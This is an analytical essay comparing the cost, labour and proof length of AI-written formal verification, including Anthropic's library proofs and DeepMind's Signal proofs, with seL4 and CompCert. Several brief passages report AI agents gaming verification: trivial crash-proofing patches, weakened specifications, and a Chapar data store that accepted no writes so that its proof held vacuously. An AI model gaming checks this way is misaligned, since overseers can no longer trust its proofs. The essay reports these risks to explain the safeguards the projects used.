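"Hundreds" means at least 200, or an average of more than one and a half per library if all of them were in the 123 libraries. That is a lot for code that had already been fuzzed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which did the verification work, also uses OSS-Fuzz to measure how well Claude can attack software, and its results give a rough comparison. Anthropic reports that it ran two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, once at each of about 7,000 entry points. Each model reached the lowest of five severity levels, a basic crash, at 150 to 175 entry points and the next level at about 100. For each model, the two levels together make up at most 4% of the entry points.

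The proof attempts seem to have found far more bugs per target. The comparison is loose, since a single run is much less work than a proof, and the total includes bugs that an attacker might find hard to use. But there is reason to expect a difference, because someone looking for a crash can stop after finding one or running out of ideas, while a proof of crash freedom must account for every instruction the program can reach.

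The number is a poor measure of danger, because neither report divides the bugs by severity. An underflow that lets an attacker write to memory is much worse than a failed assertion that stops the program, but the theorem does not distinguish between them.

### The published proofs and the failed attempts

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications for targets it could not prove, and the parts of the trusted base that were not yet public. It has invited others to verify the work.

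Anyone can read the specifications and the machine model, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun Rocq on the published proofs. The proofs for targets that Claude had to patch are unpublished, so outsiders still depend on Anthropic's account of them. Publishing those proofs would mean publishing the patched code, which attackers could compare with the original to find the bug, possibly before the library's maintainers had released a fix. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding them, the published proofs omit the work that would best show how Claude deals with faulty code.

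The specifications without proofs show that some attempts failed. EconoTimes doesn't say how many, and neither it nor OpenNET explains how Anthropic chose the 123 libraries. Both facts matter for the claim that verification is now feasible at a much larger scale. Claude's 239 proved entry points would be a success rate of 80% if it attempted 300, but 3.4% if it attempted all 7,000 in the Red Team's collection. The first rate would mean that most code with a fuzz test can now be verified, and the second that only a small and perhaps unusually easy part of it can.

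The programs are probably fairly small, judging by the binary that OpenNET describes. Its 18,000 instructions, at four bytes each, come to 72 kilobytes, including any code from the C library. OSS-Fuzz also tests video players, web browsers and database engines, whose binaries are tens or hundreds of times larger. Their size would matter less if the entry point exercised only a small part of the program, since the proof has to cover only the code that the entry point can reach.

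Failed attempts may also be less informative than they look. A proof can fail because the program has a bug that Claude didn't manage to repair, because the property is true but Claude ran out of time, or because the test itself misuses the library. Other groups can use the published specifications to try to find out which reason applies. The specifications can also serve as a benchmark for later models, because each is an exact statement that either has a proof or doesn't.

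### Two proofs of more than crash freedom

Anthropic also had Claude prove stronger properties of two programs, and here no fuzz test could supply the specification.

The first program is the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses and decompresses data. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that it conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard that defines the zlib format. Many of the standard's requirements have nothing to do with crashing. For example, the first two bytes of a zlib file, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31, and the file must end with a checksum of the original data. A decompressor has to check both. One that ignored the checksum could still be proved free of crashes, but it would violate the standard and pass on damaged data without a warning.

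A proof that a library follows the standard also covers files compressed by other software, which lean-zip's round-trip theorem does not. How much the zlib theorem covers depends on its specification, because RFC 1950 describes only the wrapper around the compressed data, and a second standard, RFC 1951, describes the compression method. A theorem about the wrapper alone would be much easier to prove but much less useful.

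The second program is an interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. Claude proved it correct with Verus, which, like Dafny, relies on software that searches for proofs automatically. Unlike in the main project, the trusted base includes the compiler, because the proof is about Rust source, and the search software, which is much larger than Rocq's kernel.

The specification was the harder problem because Python has no official mathematical definition. Programmers treat CPython, the standard interpreter, as the authority on what a program should do, so the proof needed a formal description of how CPython behaves. The proof shows that the new interpreter matches this description for every program in the subset, but it can't show that the description matches CPython. If the description contained an error, the interpreter would have the same error and the proof would still be valid.

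Testing is the natural way to look for such errors. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter and CPython gave the same result for 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The differences, in about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

If none of the 1.7 million programs revealed an unknown difference, one can be 95% confident that fewer than two random programs in a million would. This bound applies only to programs like those the generator produces, which are quite different from the ones people write. The tests could also have missed a rare bug, since one that affects one random program in a hundred million would have had a 98% chance of going undetected. The proof would have failed if that bug made the interpreter depart from its specification, but if the bug were in the specification itself, neither the proof nor the tests would be likely to find it.

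## Tokens, computer time and labour, compared with the older projects

Reports on the project give only a few figures for the resources used for the 239 proofs. Each proof used over 100 million tokens by some accounts and several hundred million by others. (A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, and AI companies charge for each token a model reads or writes.) The work took a few weeks. Checking one finished proof in Rocq takes between 30 minutes and several CPU-hours (a CPU-hour is an hour's work for one processor core). Claude's attempts came to about a billion lines of Rocq, the figure Keles gives, and it kept 180 million, the figure OpenNET gives. Tools that Claude had written generated more than half of the lines.

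The reports do not give the total number of tokens, how many were read and how many were written, the bill, the hours people worked or the number of failed attempts, so any price for the project is an estimate.

### A price for the tokens

Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, has a list price of $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. A cached read, meaning input that the model has already processed earlier in the same job, costs only $0.20 per million. At those prices, and with every token of one kind, the 239 proofs would cost:

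| Tokens per proof | All output | All new input | All cached reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $478,000 | $95,600 | $4,780 |
| 300 million | $1,434,000 | $286,800 | $14,340 |
| 500 million | $2,390,000 | $478,000 | $23,900 |

These are estimates of what a customer would pay. Anthropic runs its own models and pays only for the computers.

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, and most of that range comes from the kind of token rather than the number of tokens. At each turn, an agent such as Claude rereads the job so far, reads new input (for example, Rocq's output from its last attempt) and writes the next step. If it rereads 100,000 tokens, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000, the rereading costs 2 cents, the new input 0.8 cents and the writing 2 cents, so 103,000 tokens cost 4.8 cents. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost about $47, and 239 proofs using that many tokens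 each would cost about $11,000.

That is too low, because the hypothetical agent writes fewer than a million tokens per proof. A billion lines divided among 239 proofs is about 4.2 million lines each. If Claude wrote a little under half of them, at a guessed ten tokens per line of Rocq, it wrote about 20 million tokens per proof, or 5 billion in total, which would cost $100,000. If all the other tokens were cached reads, they would add only $4,000 at 100 million tokens per proof and $23,000 at 500 million, so the disagreement about the token count has little effect on the price.

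Anthropic also charges for the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, at the same rate as other output. If Claude wrote three tokens of reasoning for each token of proof, the reasoning would add $300,000. The whole set would then cost between about $100,000 without reasoning and $420,000 with it, or $440 to $1,760 per proof.

The estimate assumes that the reported 100 million tokens include those that Claude read. If Claude wrote all of them, the tokens it reread would be extra. The imaginary agent would then need 100,000 turns for each proof, and the 239 proofs would cost about $1.15 million. At 300 million written tokens per proof, they would cost $3.4 million, slightly more than seL4. The 300 million figure seems less likely, because a model that writes 60 tokens a second without a pause produces only about 145 million in four weeks. Reaching 300 million would take at least two copies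 of Claude writing continuously on every proof, without ever waiting for Rocq.

Failed attempts add to any of these figures. If a failure uses as many tokens as a success, 300 attempts would use about a quarter more tokens than 239, and 7,000 would use about 29 times as many.

### Computer time

Checking the proofs is cheap across the whole range of times in the reports. The 239 proofs take about 120 CPU-hours to check at half an hour each, and about 1,200 at five hours each. Renting a processor core costs roughly five cents an hour, so checking every proof once would cost between $6 and $60. If Rocq checked each proof a hundred times while Claude was working on it, the total would be at most $6,000.

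Waiting for proof checks could be a bigger problem than paying for them. If Claude had to recheck a whole proof after every change and each check took half an hour, it could try at most 48 changes a day. So Rocq presumably checked the proofs in small pieces while Claude worked on them, as it usually does for people.

The programmer Langley (2026) warns in *We have proof automation now* that checking a sufficiently complicated proof can also take vast amounts of memory. A proof that no available computer can check is useless, even if every step is right. Rocq checked all 239, but memory may be one of the limits on how large a program the method can handle.

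### About one person-year of labour

Anthropic's post names 15 authors. If they all worked full time for three weeks, the labour came to 45 person-weeks, or about one person-year. Four weeks would make it 1.3 person-years. The true figure may be lower, since people named on such a post seldom all work full time on one project, or higher, since this estimate leaves out anyone the post doesn't name and any preparation before the few weeks began.

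One person-year for 239 proofs is less than a working day per proof. Nobody had to write a specification, which would be hard to do in a day for an unfamiliar library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the National University of Singapore, explains that software generates each theorem from the compiled test and that people write no part of it by hand. If Claude patches the library, the software generates a new theorem for the patched binary.

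The patches probably took more of people's time. Lim and colleagues say the project penalized patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch, all to discourage Claude from making programs trivially crash-free. If people did the auditing and spent half an hour on each of 200 patches, the audits would have taken 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. That is well under a person-year, though half an hour isn't long to judge a change to a decompressor someone else wrote.

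The estimate also excludes Theorem's earlier work. The theorems depend on the company's mathematical descriptions of the RISC-V processor and of Linux processes, and the reports don't give the time spent writing them. Theorem also had experience generating specifications automatically. Its *lf-lean* describes a tool called rocq-dove, which takes any Rocq source code and produces the theorem that a correct translation into Lean must satisfy. The company tried it on all 1,276 statements in a textbook, and language models produced verified translations of 97% of them.

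seL4's 20 person-years do include such work, since nine of them went into tools, frameworks and libraries. So the two totals, one person-year and twenty, cover different things. A fairer figure for seL4 is the team's forecast of six person-years for verifying a second kernel with the tools already in place.

Elapsed time fell more than labour did. The seL4 project took years, and adding people would not have shortened it proportionally, because they would have needed training and the proofs depended on one another. The 239 proofs are separate jobs, so 239 copies of Claude can work on them at once.

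### Why lines of proof measure cost badly

Claude wrote a billion lines in a few weeks and kept 180 million of them. The seL4 proof and CompCert projects produced 10,000 to 12,500 lines per person-year, a rate at which 180 million lines would have taken 14,400 to 18,000 person-years. But no team would have written that many lines, because people who have to write a proof themselves look for a short one.

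How long a proof is depends largely on how its author writes it. The binary for `lookup` reads four bytes, the last of which is 4*i* + 3 bytes from the start of the table. The proof needs the fact that this is at most 39. In Rocq it takes two lines:

```coq
Lemma last_byte : forall i : nat, i <= 9 -> 4 * i + 3 <= 39.
Proof. intros i H. lia. Qed.
```

The first line states the fact. The second uses `lia`, a procedure that comes with Rocq and solves simple arithmetic problems like this one. Someone who didn't know about `lia` could write at least ten lines to handle the ten values of `i` one at a time. A tool that spelled out every arithmetic step could produce a hundred lines. Rocq's kernel accepts all three proofs, and they establish the same fact.

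Langley says that once the statement is right, it generally matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. The exception was what the seL4 group called proof engineering, the work of structuring proofs so that they are easy to repair when the code changes. Langley thinks this may matter much less with enough automation. If a model can easily produce a new proof, there is little reason to keep the old one short or tidy.

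Claude's proof for cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes the data format JSON, is about 630,000 lines long for 391 lines of C, a ratio of about 1,600 to 1. The ratio for seL4 was 23 to 1. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that Claude needed about 70 times as much proof for each line of code.

Only about a tenth of the proof, 63,000 lines, concerns cJSON itself, which is about 160 lines for each line of C. The other 567,000 presumably cover the rest of the binary, such as the code that starts the program, the parts of the C library that manage memory and copy data, and the checks that the compiler adds. Lim and colleagues say that the project compiled C and C++ code with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which insert checks that crash the program on an invalid memory access or an undefined operation. The theorem can then cover memory errors just by ruling out crashes,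 but the proof has to deal with all the added instructions.

Most programs in C need the same surrounding code, so a human team would prove it correct once and reuse the result. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared dependencies as a future improvement, which suggests that Claude mostly proved such code again for each target. If every proof contained as much of this material as cJSON's, it would account for 135 million of the 180 million lines. The length of a typical proof also suggests repetition. Lim and colleagues put it at about 600,000 lines, slightly less than cJSON's, even though many of the other libraries must be larger than 391 lines.

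Proof length varies less per machine instruction than per line of C. OpenNET's figures work out at 33 lines of proof per instruction. At that rate, the eight instructions of `lookup` would need about 265 lines of proof, or 66 for each of its four lines of C. A sanitizer check before the load could easily double the number of instructions and bring the ratio to about 130, not far from the 160 for cJSON. Much of the gap between 23 and 160 may therefore come from measuring proofs about instructions against lines of C.

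Even within one project, the number of lines depends on what one includes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports an AI-written proof about xv6, a small operating system made for teaching, and breaks it down unusually carefully:

| Part of the xv6 development | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1,597,440 |
| Written by AI agents, leaving out what tools generated | 1,266,274 |
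| About the xv6 kernel | 724,667 |
| Proofs of whole functions | 445,970 |

Any of these figures could be reported as the length of the proof, and the first is more than three times the last. The tool-generated part includes the kernel's machine code, copied into Rocq as data. Copying it takes no effort, and it proves nothing. But a count of proof lines also leaves out the 165,505 lines of design notes that the agents wrote, which added to the token cost.

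The length of a proof also doesn't show how difficult it is. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove a theorem that had been famous for more than three centuries. The proofs about the libraries are nearly 14 times as long in total, but their mathematics is no harder. Most of their steps are like those shown for `lookup`, which involve keeping track of many small facts, none of them difficult.

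### The three projects side by side

The table compares Claude's proofs with the first complete seL4 proof and CompCert. The labour and cost figures for Claude's proofs are both estimates. CompCert's cost is an estimate based on seL4's rate of pay, about $139,000 per person-year.

| | Claude's proofs (2026) | seL4 (2009) | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No crash in 239 fuzz tests, for any input under 64 MB | Functional correctness of the kernel | Compiled code behaves as the C source requires |
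| Level of code | RISC-V binary | C source | Functions in Rocq's own language |
| Size of program | About 18,000 instructions in a typical binary | 8,700 lines | About 6,000 lines |
| Lines of proof | 180 million | 200,000 | 32,000 |
| Proof-to-code ratio | About 33 per instruction | 23 per line | 5 per line |
| Labour | About 1 person-year, without earlier tools and models | 20 person-years, 9 of them on tools | 3 to 4 person-years |
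| Money | $100,000 to $420,000 for tokens, plus labour | About $3.1 million | $420,000 to $560,000 |

At seL4's rate of pay, the person-year of labour on Claude's proofs would add $139,000 to the cost. The true figure is probably several times higher, since engineers at AI companies earn far more than academic researchers did in 2009. So labour may have cost more than tokens, even though Claude wrote all the proofs.

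CompCert's figures also vary by source. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives it three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, while Leroy gives four person-years for a later, longer version. The 42,000 lines match Donaldson's combined count for the compiler, the language descriptions and the proof, so they are not all proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, while Donaldson's counts give a little over five. Since two careful sources can differ by half about one well-known program, a ratio of 23 in one project and 33 in another isn't evidence that the projects really differ.

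### Which comparisons are fair

Crash freedom is a much weaker property than functional correctness, but this may explain less of the difference in effort than one would expect. If a proof that seL4 never crashes had needed all of the kernel's invariants and nothing else, it would still have taken 6.4 person-years instead of 11, a reduction of a little over 40%.

A bigger difference is that seL4's theorem covers any program that uses the kernel, whatever system calls it makes and in whatever order, while each of Claude's theorems covers only one test. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks. Its read function should never copy more than the data that remains, but it mistakenly limits the request to the total size of the data. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes it. On a first read the remaining data and the total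 are the same, so the test never crashes and the theorem about it is true. But a program that has 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice will run 16 bytes past the end on the second read, even though it uses the library as intended.

To rule out such bugs, a proof must cover every permitted sequence of calls. Lim and colleagues have written tests that generate such sequences for 29 libraries. They expect these tests to be harder to prove, because the prover has to reason about sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. seL4's invariants, which address the same difficulty, were the most expensive part of its proof. So a low price for proving the fuzz tests does not imply a low price for a guarantee like seL4's.

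Other differences make Claude's task harder than seL4's. The seL4 proof of 2009 stopped at the C code, while Claude's proofs cover a whole process from its first instruction to its exit, including the C library and all the sanitizer checks. According to Lim and colleagues, they also hold for every response the modelled operating system can give and every way it can lay out memory. For example, if a program asks for more memory, the proof must hold whether or not the program gets it.

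It is hard to say how much this adds. Extending seL4's guarantee from C to the binary took about two person-years, a tenth of the original effort, but it built on the finished proof about the C code. There is little to compare with for proofs made directly about whole processes. Leip believes that the proof Zellic published on 30 October 2026 is the first to cover a complete Linux process running an x86 program with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. AI models produced that proof too, with expert guidance. If Leip is right, nobody knows how much work such a proof would have taken without AI, at least for x86.

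Price per line of code is also an imperfect measure. With labour at seL4's rate of pay, each of Claude's proofs cost between about $1,000 and $2,300. For cJSON, that comes to between $2.60 and $6 per line of C. The seL4 team estimated that a repeat project would cost $127 per line, so Claude's price appears to be at least 20 times lower.

However, seL4 is 22 times the size of cJSON, which has 391 lines. If the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's size, as seL4's records suggest, people could verify 391 lines in about 1/495 of seL4's 11 person-years. That is five working days, or about $3,100, which is not much more than Claude's price. At the half-day per line that Kleppmann took from seL4, the same work would take 196 days and cost about $124,000. The first estimate extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the programs it came from, and the second ignores that smaller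 programs take less work per line. The two estimates differ by a factor of 40, so they can't establish how much cheaper Claude was per line.

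## What other AI-assisted verification projects report

The older projects don't show how much cheaper proofs have become, but recent ones can show whether others have achieved results like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind announced the most similar result on 10 November 2026, nineteen days after Anthropic's post. Its system, AlphaProof Code, proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Smaller projects have used language models to verify a distributed database, a simulated processor and part of a programming language.

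### What AlphaProof Code proved about Signal

Before two people exchange messages on Signal, their phones run a handshake called PQXDH, which gives both phones the same secret without sending it. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then produces a new secret for every message. In its simplest part, each phone computes

> *k*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ₙ)

where *k*ₙ is the secret behind message *n* and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The phone deletes *k*ₙ after using it. A thief who copies *k*₁₀₀ from the phone can compute *k*₁₀₁ and the secrets that follow, but not *k*₉₉, so old messages stay private. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

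To shut the thief out again, the phones regularly agree on a fresh random secret *s* and mix it in, so that the next secret is *H*(*k*ₙ, *s*). Someone who knows *k*ₙ but not *s* can't compute it. This property, called post-compromise security, holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the thief no longer has access to the phone.

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties for Signal's code, along with authentication (a message comes from the person it seems to come from) and the secrecy of the handshake. They proved ten theorems in all, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

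Crash freedom implies none of these properties. A version of libsignal that never deleted old secrets could lack forward secrecy without ever crashing. The properties also concern more than one run of one program. An attacker may intercept, delay, repeat or alter anything the phones send each other, and the theorems have to cover every such attack.

Cryptographers describe the attacker in two ways, and the project used both. A symbolic proof idealises the cryptography, so that the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key, can never reverse *H* and never makes a lucky guess. A computational proof allows any attack that a program could carry out in a reasonable time, including guessing, and limits the chance that it succeeds. Such a theorem usually has roughly this form:

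> chance of breaking the protocol ≤ chance of breaking *H* + chance of breaking the key exchange + a very small number

The proof assumes that *H* and the key exchange are hard to break. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer. The project therefore offers only this idealised kind of proof for quantum attacks, which PQXDH is meant to resist.

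Most earlier work on protocols like Signal's covered only the design. A proof about the binary also has to show that the machine instructions implement that design correctly. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, reports that the verified code is 560 KB, or about 140,000 instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture that most phones use. That is nearly eight times the size of the typical binary in Anthropic's project.

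The 6.5 million lines of Lean come to about 46 lines per instruction, compared with about 33 for Anthropic's typical proof. These ratios are surprisingly close, given that the projects used different models, proof assistants and processors, and Google proved much more than crash freedom. Perhaps most of the lines in both projects keep track of registers and memory, which any proof about a binary has to do.

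DeepMind has published two different line counts. The one-sentence summary of its announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which is used for search engines and link previews, gives "over three million lines". The body of the post, as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), gives "over six million", which agrees with the paper. The most likely explanation is that someone wrote the summary before the agents had finished and never updated it, but the lower count could instead leave out some category of lines.

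### Human-guided specifications, autonomous proofs

AI models helped translate Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and human experts reviewed every statement. Antipov names the models as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, so DeepMind used a competitor's model for part of the work.

Gemini agents then wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the specification people had approved. Otherwise, an agent could have weakened the specification until it was trivial to prove.

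Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asked who was going to read six million lines, and estimated that a paperback holds about 10,000 lines. At that rate, the whole proof would fill 650 paperbacks, but the 26,000 trusted lines, the only ones people have to get right, would fill fewer than three.

People still need to read the trusted lines carefully. Five people working for four weeks have about 100 working days in total, so to read every trusted line once, each person would have to read 260 lines a day and do nothing else. That is possible, but fast for definitions in which one wrong symbol can make a theorem useless. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for a second look. If that means 1% of the lines, people had another 65,000 to examine.

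Antipov reports that five specialists directed the agents. At four weeks each, that is 20 person-weeks, or a little under half a person-year. If all of the paper's nine authors worked full time, the total would be 36 person-weeks. Both figures are below the rough estimate of one person-year for Anthropic's project.

The order is reversed when effort is measured per theorem. Anthropic's 239 theorems took less than a working day each, because the fuzz tests supplied the specifications. DeepMind's ten took at least two person-weeks each, even though agents wrote the proofs. The difference roughly indicates how much more work it takes to prove properties that somebody has to define than to prove crash freedom, though security proofs are also inherently harder.

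Twenty person-weeks is probably too low for the whole effort, since the project drew on earlier formal verification of Signal that people had done without AI. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the computing cost, but VPNLab.io reports that Google told *Wired* the method is computationally demanding. Chaudhuri added that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

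### What the Signal theorems leave out

DeepMind verified the binary of a small command-line program linked with libsignal. The program does only what two people need to start a conversation and exchange messages, and the theorems cover only the parts of the library it uses. They do not cover group chats, accounts with several devices or the rest of the phone apps.

The proofs don't cover key generation either, although every theorem depends on it. If a phone chose its keys predictably, an attacker could guess them without breaking the cryptography. This has happened with other software. In 2008 the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, discovered that for almost two years their copy of the encryption library OpenSSL had been choosing keys of each common type from only about 32,000 possibilities.

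Side channels are a third omission. A program that takes slightly longer when a secret bit is 1 can reveal the bit to anyone who can time it precisely. A machine model that records what each instruction does to memory and registers, but not how long it takes, can't distinguish such a program from a safe one.

The theorems concern version 0.105.4 of libsignal, compiled with one compiler for 64-bit ARM Linux. DeepMind expects them to apply to the phone apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. WhatsApp implements the same protocol in its own software, and Antipov mentions an independent 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web. The technology site 9to5Mac nevertheless reported in its headline that the analysis also proved WhatsApp's encryption secure.

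An attacker can also bypass the encryption. Antipov gives the example of linking an extra device to a victim's account, which lets the attacker read new messages while every theorem about the cryptography remains true.

### Two old bugs, put back on purpose

DeepMind tested whether its specification was strong enough by restoring two bugs, which Signal had fixed long ago, in copies of the program. One made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check on a public key when two people reconnected. For each copy, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

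That is much more informative than failing to prove the theorem, since a prover can fail for many reasons. For the faulty `lookup`, with `i > 10` in place of `i >= 10`, the equivalent result would be:

> There is a table `a` of ten cells and a 32-bit integer `i` such that `lookup(a, i)` reads memory outside `a`.

The proof uses `i` = 10. If the specification had been too weak to exclude the bug, the faulty program would have satisfied it, and no such proof would exist.

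However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team chose them. The team also knew about them beforehand, so whoever wrote the specifications could have had them in mind. A better test would reintroduce every past security bug within the theorems' scope, or let an outsider invent new ones.

The team found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, though its method may not reveal every mistake. According to Antipov, the team did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, from which the Triple Ratchet developed.

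Claude's project found hundreds of bugs in the open-source libraries. The difference from Signal has ordinary explanations. Specialists have studied Signal for years, and its core is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors common in C.

### A distributed database in ten hours

Anthropic and DeepMind worked on existing programs. A model that also writes the program can choose a design that is easy to prove correct, as Leroy did with CompCert. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on key-value stores, simple databases that keep copies of the same data on several computers.

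The main comparison is with Chapar, a family of key-value stores that experts had verified by hand. Its specification requires causal consistency. Suppose Ann posts "I've lost my ring" and then "Found it!", and Ben replies "Great news!" to the second post. Under causal consistency, nobody can see Ben's reply on a computer that hasn't yet received Ann's second post. Otherwise, someone who had seen only her first post might think Ben was pleased about the loss. Messages between computers can arrive in so many orders that testing covers only a tiny share of them.

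The system uses Rocq's `Admitted` feature, which temporarily accepts a statement without a proof. An agent writes part of the program, states what the missing parts must do, marks those statements as admitted and uses Rocq to check whether everything fits together so far. It then fills the gaps one at a time. If the number of gaps stops falling, a second agent suggests an intermediate step or starts again with a new design. A finished proof must not contain any admitted statements.

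On the Chapar task, the first design stored each computer's entire state in one large object, so each step of the proof had to cover all keys and messages together, and the proof got stuck. The next design gave each key its own small table, and the proof split into one easy case per key. Heiser's argument for dividing a kernel into modules implies the same kind of reduction in proof work, but here the agents were free to reorganise the program to achieve it.

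All three runs succeeded, with a median time of 10 hours and a median cost of $148. Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's general coding agents, failed every run on the same task with the same time and budget. Across seven specifications, the new system succeeded in 20 of 21 runs, averaging 6.8 hours and $106. When the researchers made it fix the program before starting the proof, it never completed Chapar.

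Agarwal and colleagues cite nine to twelve months of expert effort for the original Chapar proof and call their system roughly 200 times faster. That ratio corresponds to twelve months, or about 2,000 working hours, compared with the system's ten hours. Nine months would give a ratio of about 150. At seL4's rate of pay, the experts' time would have cost $104,000 to $139,000, which is 700 to 940 times $148.

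Those ratios compare different jobs, because Chapar's creators had to work out how to verify such a store, while the agents began with the finished specification. The original proof has also been public for years, so it may have been in the models' training data. The estimate for the human work has better support than most, though, because Mohsen Lesani, one of Chapar's creators, co-wrote the new paper.

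The experiment also produced a useless proof. On another specification, a version of the system without its final audit wrote a data store that accepted a write only if a certain condition held, and the condition was always false. Because the store never accepted any data, it never violated consistency, and Rocq accepted the proof.

### A simulated processor in half an hour

Fang removed people from the specification stage as well. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 received written requirements for a program that simulates a RISC-V processor with 47 instructions. Within 30 minutes it wrote the specifications, the program and the proofs, a total of 1,859 lines of Rocq. A translation tool turned the program into 2,848 lines of C++. At 60 tokens a second, one copy of the model would produce 108,000 tokens in half an hour, which would cost about $2 at the price of Opus 5.5.

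One instruction, JALR, shows what the proofs establish. It adds an offset to the number in a register, sets the last bit of the result to 0 and jumps to that address. It also saves the address of the next instruction, which is the current address plus 4. The agent specified it with four properties:

1. The chosen register receives the current address plus 4.
2. The new address is the sum of the register and the offset, with the last bit set to 0.
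3. The last bit of the new address is 0.
4. Nothing else changes.

The third property follows from the second, which nearly copies the program's own computation of the new address. The fourth is the most useful because it rules out an instruction that has its intended effect but also corrupts an unrelated register.

If the agent had misread the manual and set the last two bits to 0, it could have made the same mistake in both the program and the specification, and Rocq would then have accepted the proof. The simulator passed 265 tests, but a language model also wrote those and might have repeated the error. Twelve hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs, but this doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

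So the 30 minutes and DeepMind's four weeks are not directly comparable, because the two teams did different work. Much of the four weeks presumably went into making sure that the theorems were the right ones. The guarantee also covers only the Rocq code. Fang assumes that the translation to C++ is correct, and the C++ that handles input and output has no proof.

### An expert with an assistant

Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, worked more closely with the model when he verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that control assets on a blockchain. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. Lean's developers report that the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

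Claude repaired broken proofs, extended patterns Sergey had established, and handled routine cases. Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. Working out how to reason about calls from one function to another took two days.

At 220 working days a year, the estimate of five to six months without AI is 92 to 110 days, so AI made the work about four times as fast. Sergey and Claude produced about 1,440 lines a day, roughly 32 times the seL4 team's rate of 45. But the estimate without AI implies 355 to 424 lines a day, which is eight or nine times the seL4 rate. Most of the 32-fold difference therefore comes from comparing different kinds of proof, written with different tools.

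A factor of four is also far below the 200 reported for Chapar, partly because Sergey stayed involved throughout and human thinking has not sped up. If a proof needs one day of human thought for every three days of routine work, even an assistant that does the routine work instantly can only speed up the proof by a factor of four.

### Two checks on size and price

AI agents wrote 79% of the Rocq code in Kaashoek and colleagues' proof about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, and tools generated the rest. The agents' design notes probably helped them continue the work after it grew too long for them to read all at once.

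The part about the kernel itself is 3.6 times as long as the first seL4 proof. Since xv6 is a teaching system, this is further evidence that AI-written proofs are long, though a proof about machine code would be longer than one about C anyway.

Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem provides a check on the price. It took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, which would cost $120,000 at Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million. Producing that many tokens in 11 days would take about 105 copies of the model, each writing 60 tokens a second without pause.

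The result was 13 million lines of Lean, so Claude wrote about 460 tokens per line, including its reasoning and failed attempts. At the same price per token, the upper estimate of $420,000 for the library proofs would buy about 117 tokens for each of the 180 million lines that Claude kept. At the Fermat proof's 460 tokens per line, those lines would need 83 billion tokens and cost $1.66 million. If Claude's tools generated half of the lines at almost no cost, the total would be about $830,000, or $3,500 per proof.

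That would mean about 170 million output tokens per proof, which roughly fits the reports of "over 100 million" and "several hundred million". Research mathematics probably takes more reasoning per line than proofs about memory addresses, so the libraries may have cost less than $420,000, but they could also have cost more. At the same rate, the Signal proof would have taken three billion tokens, or about $60,000 at Anthropic's prices, but DeepMind's agents may have worked quite differently.

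### Where the projects agree, and what they share

| Project | Property | People's part | Time | Model and reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | Security of one-to-one Signal messaging | Five people; reviewed every specification | 4 weeks | Gemini agents; cost undisclosed |
| Chapar task | Causal consistency | Supplied the specification | 10 hours | Mainly Codex with GPT-5.4; $148 |
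| RISC-V simulator | Properties the agent chose for 47 instructions | Supplied written requirements | 30 minutes | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Move borrow checker | Correctness of the checker | One expert, throughout | 27 working days | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A mathematical theorem | Claude worked largely on its own | 11 days | Claude; 6 billion output tokens |

Other projects have reported results similar to Anthropic's. Models from three companies have written substantial proofs in Rocq or Lean, about programs as different as an encryption library and a database. The reported times range from half an hour to a little over five weeks. It would be hard to explain all these results by one company's choice of libraries or one unusually good model.

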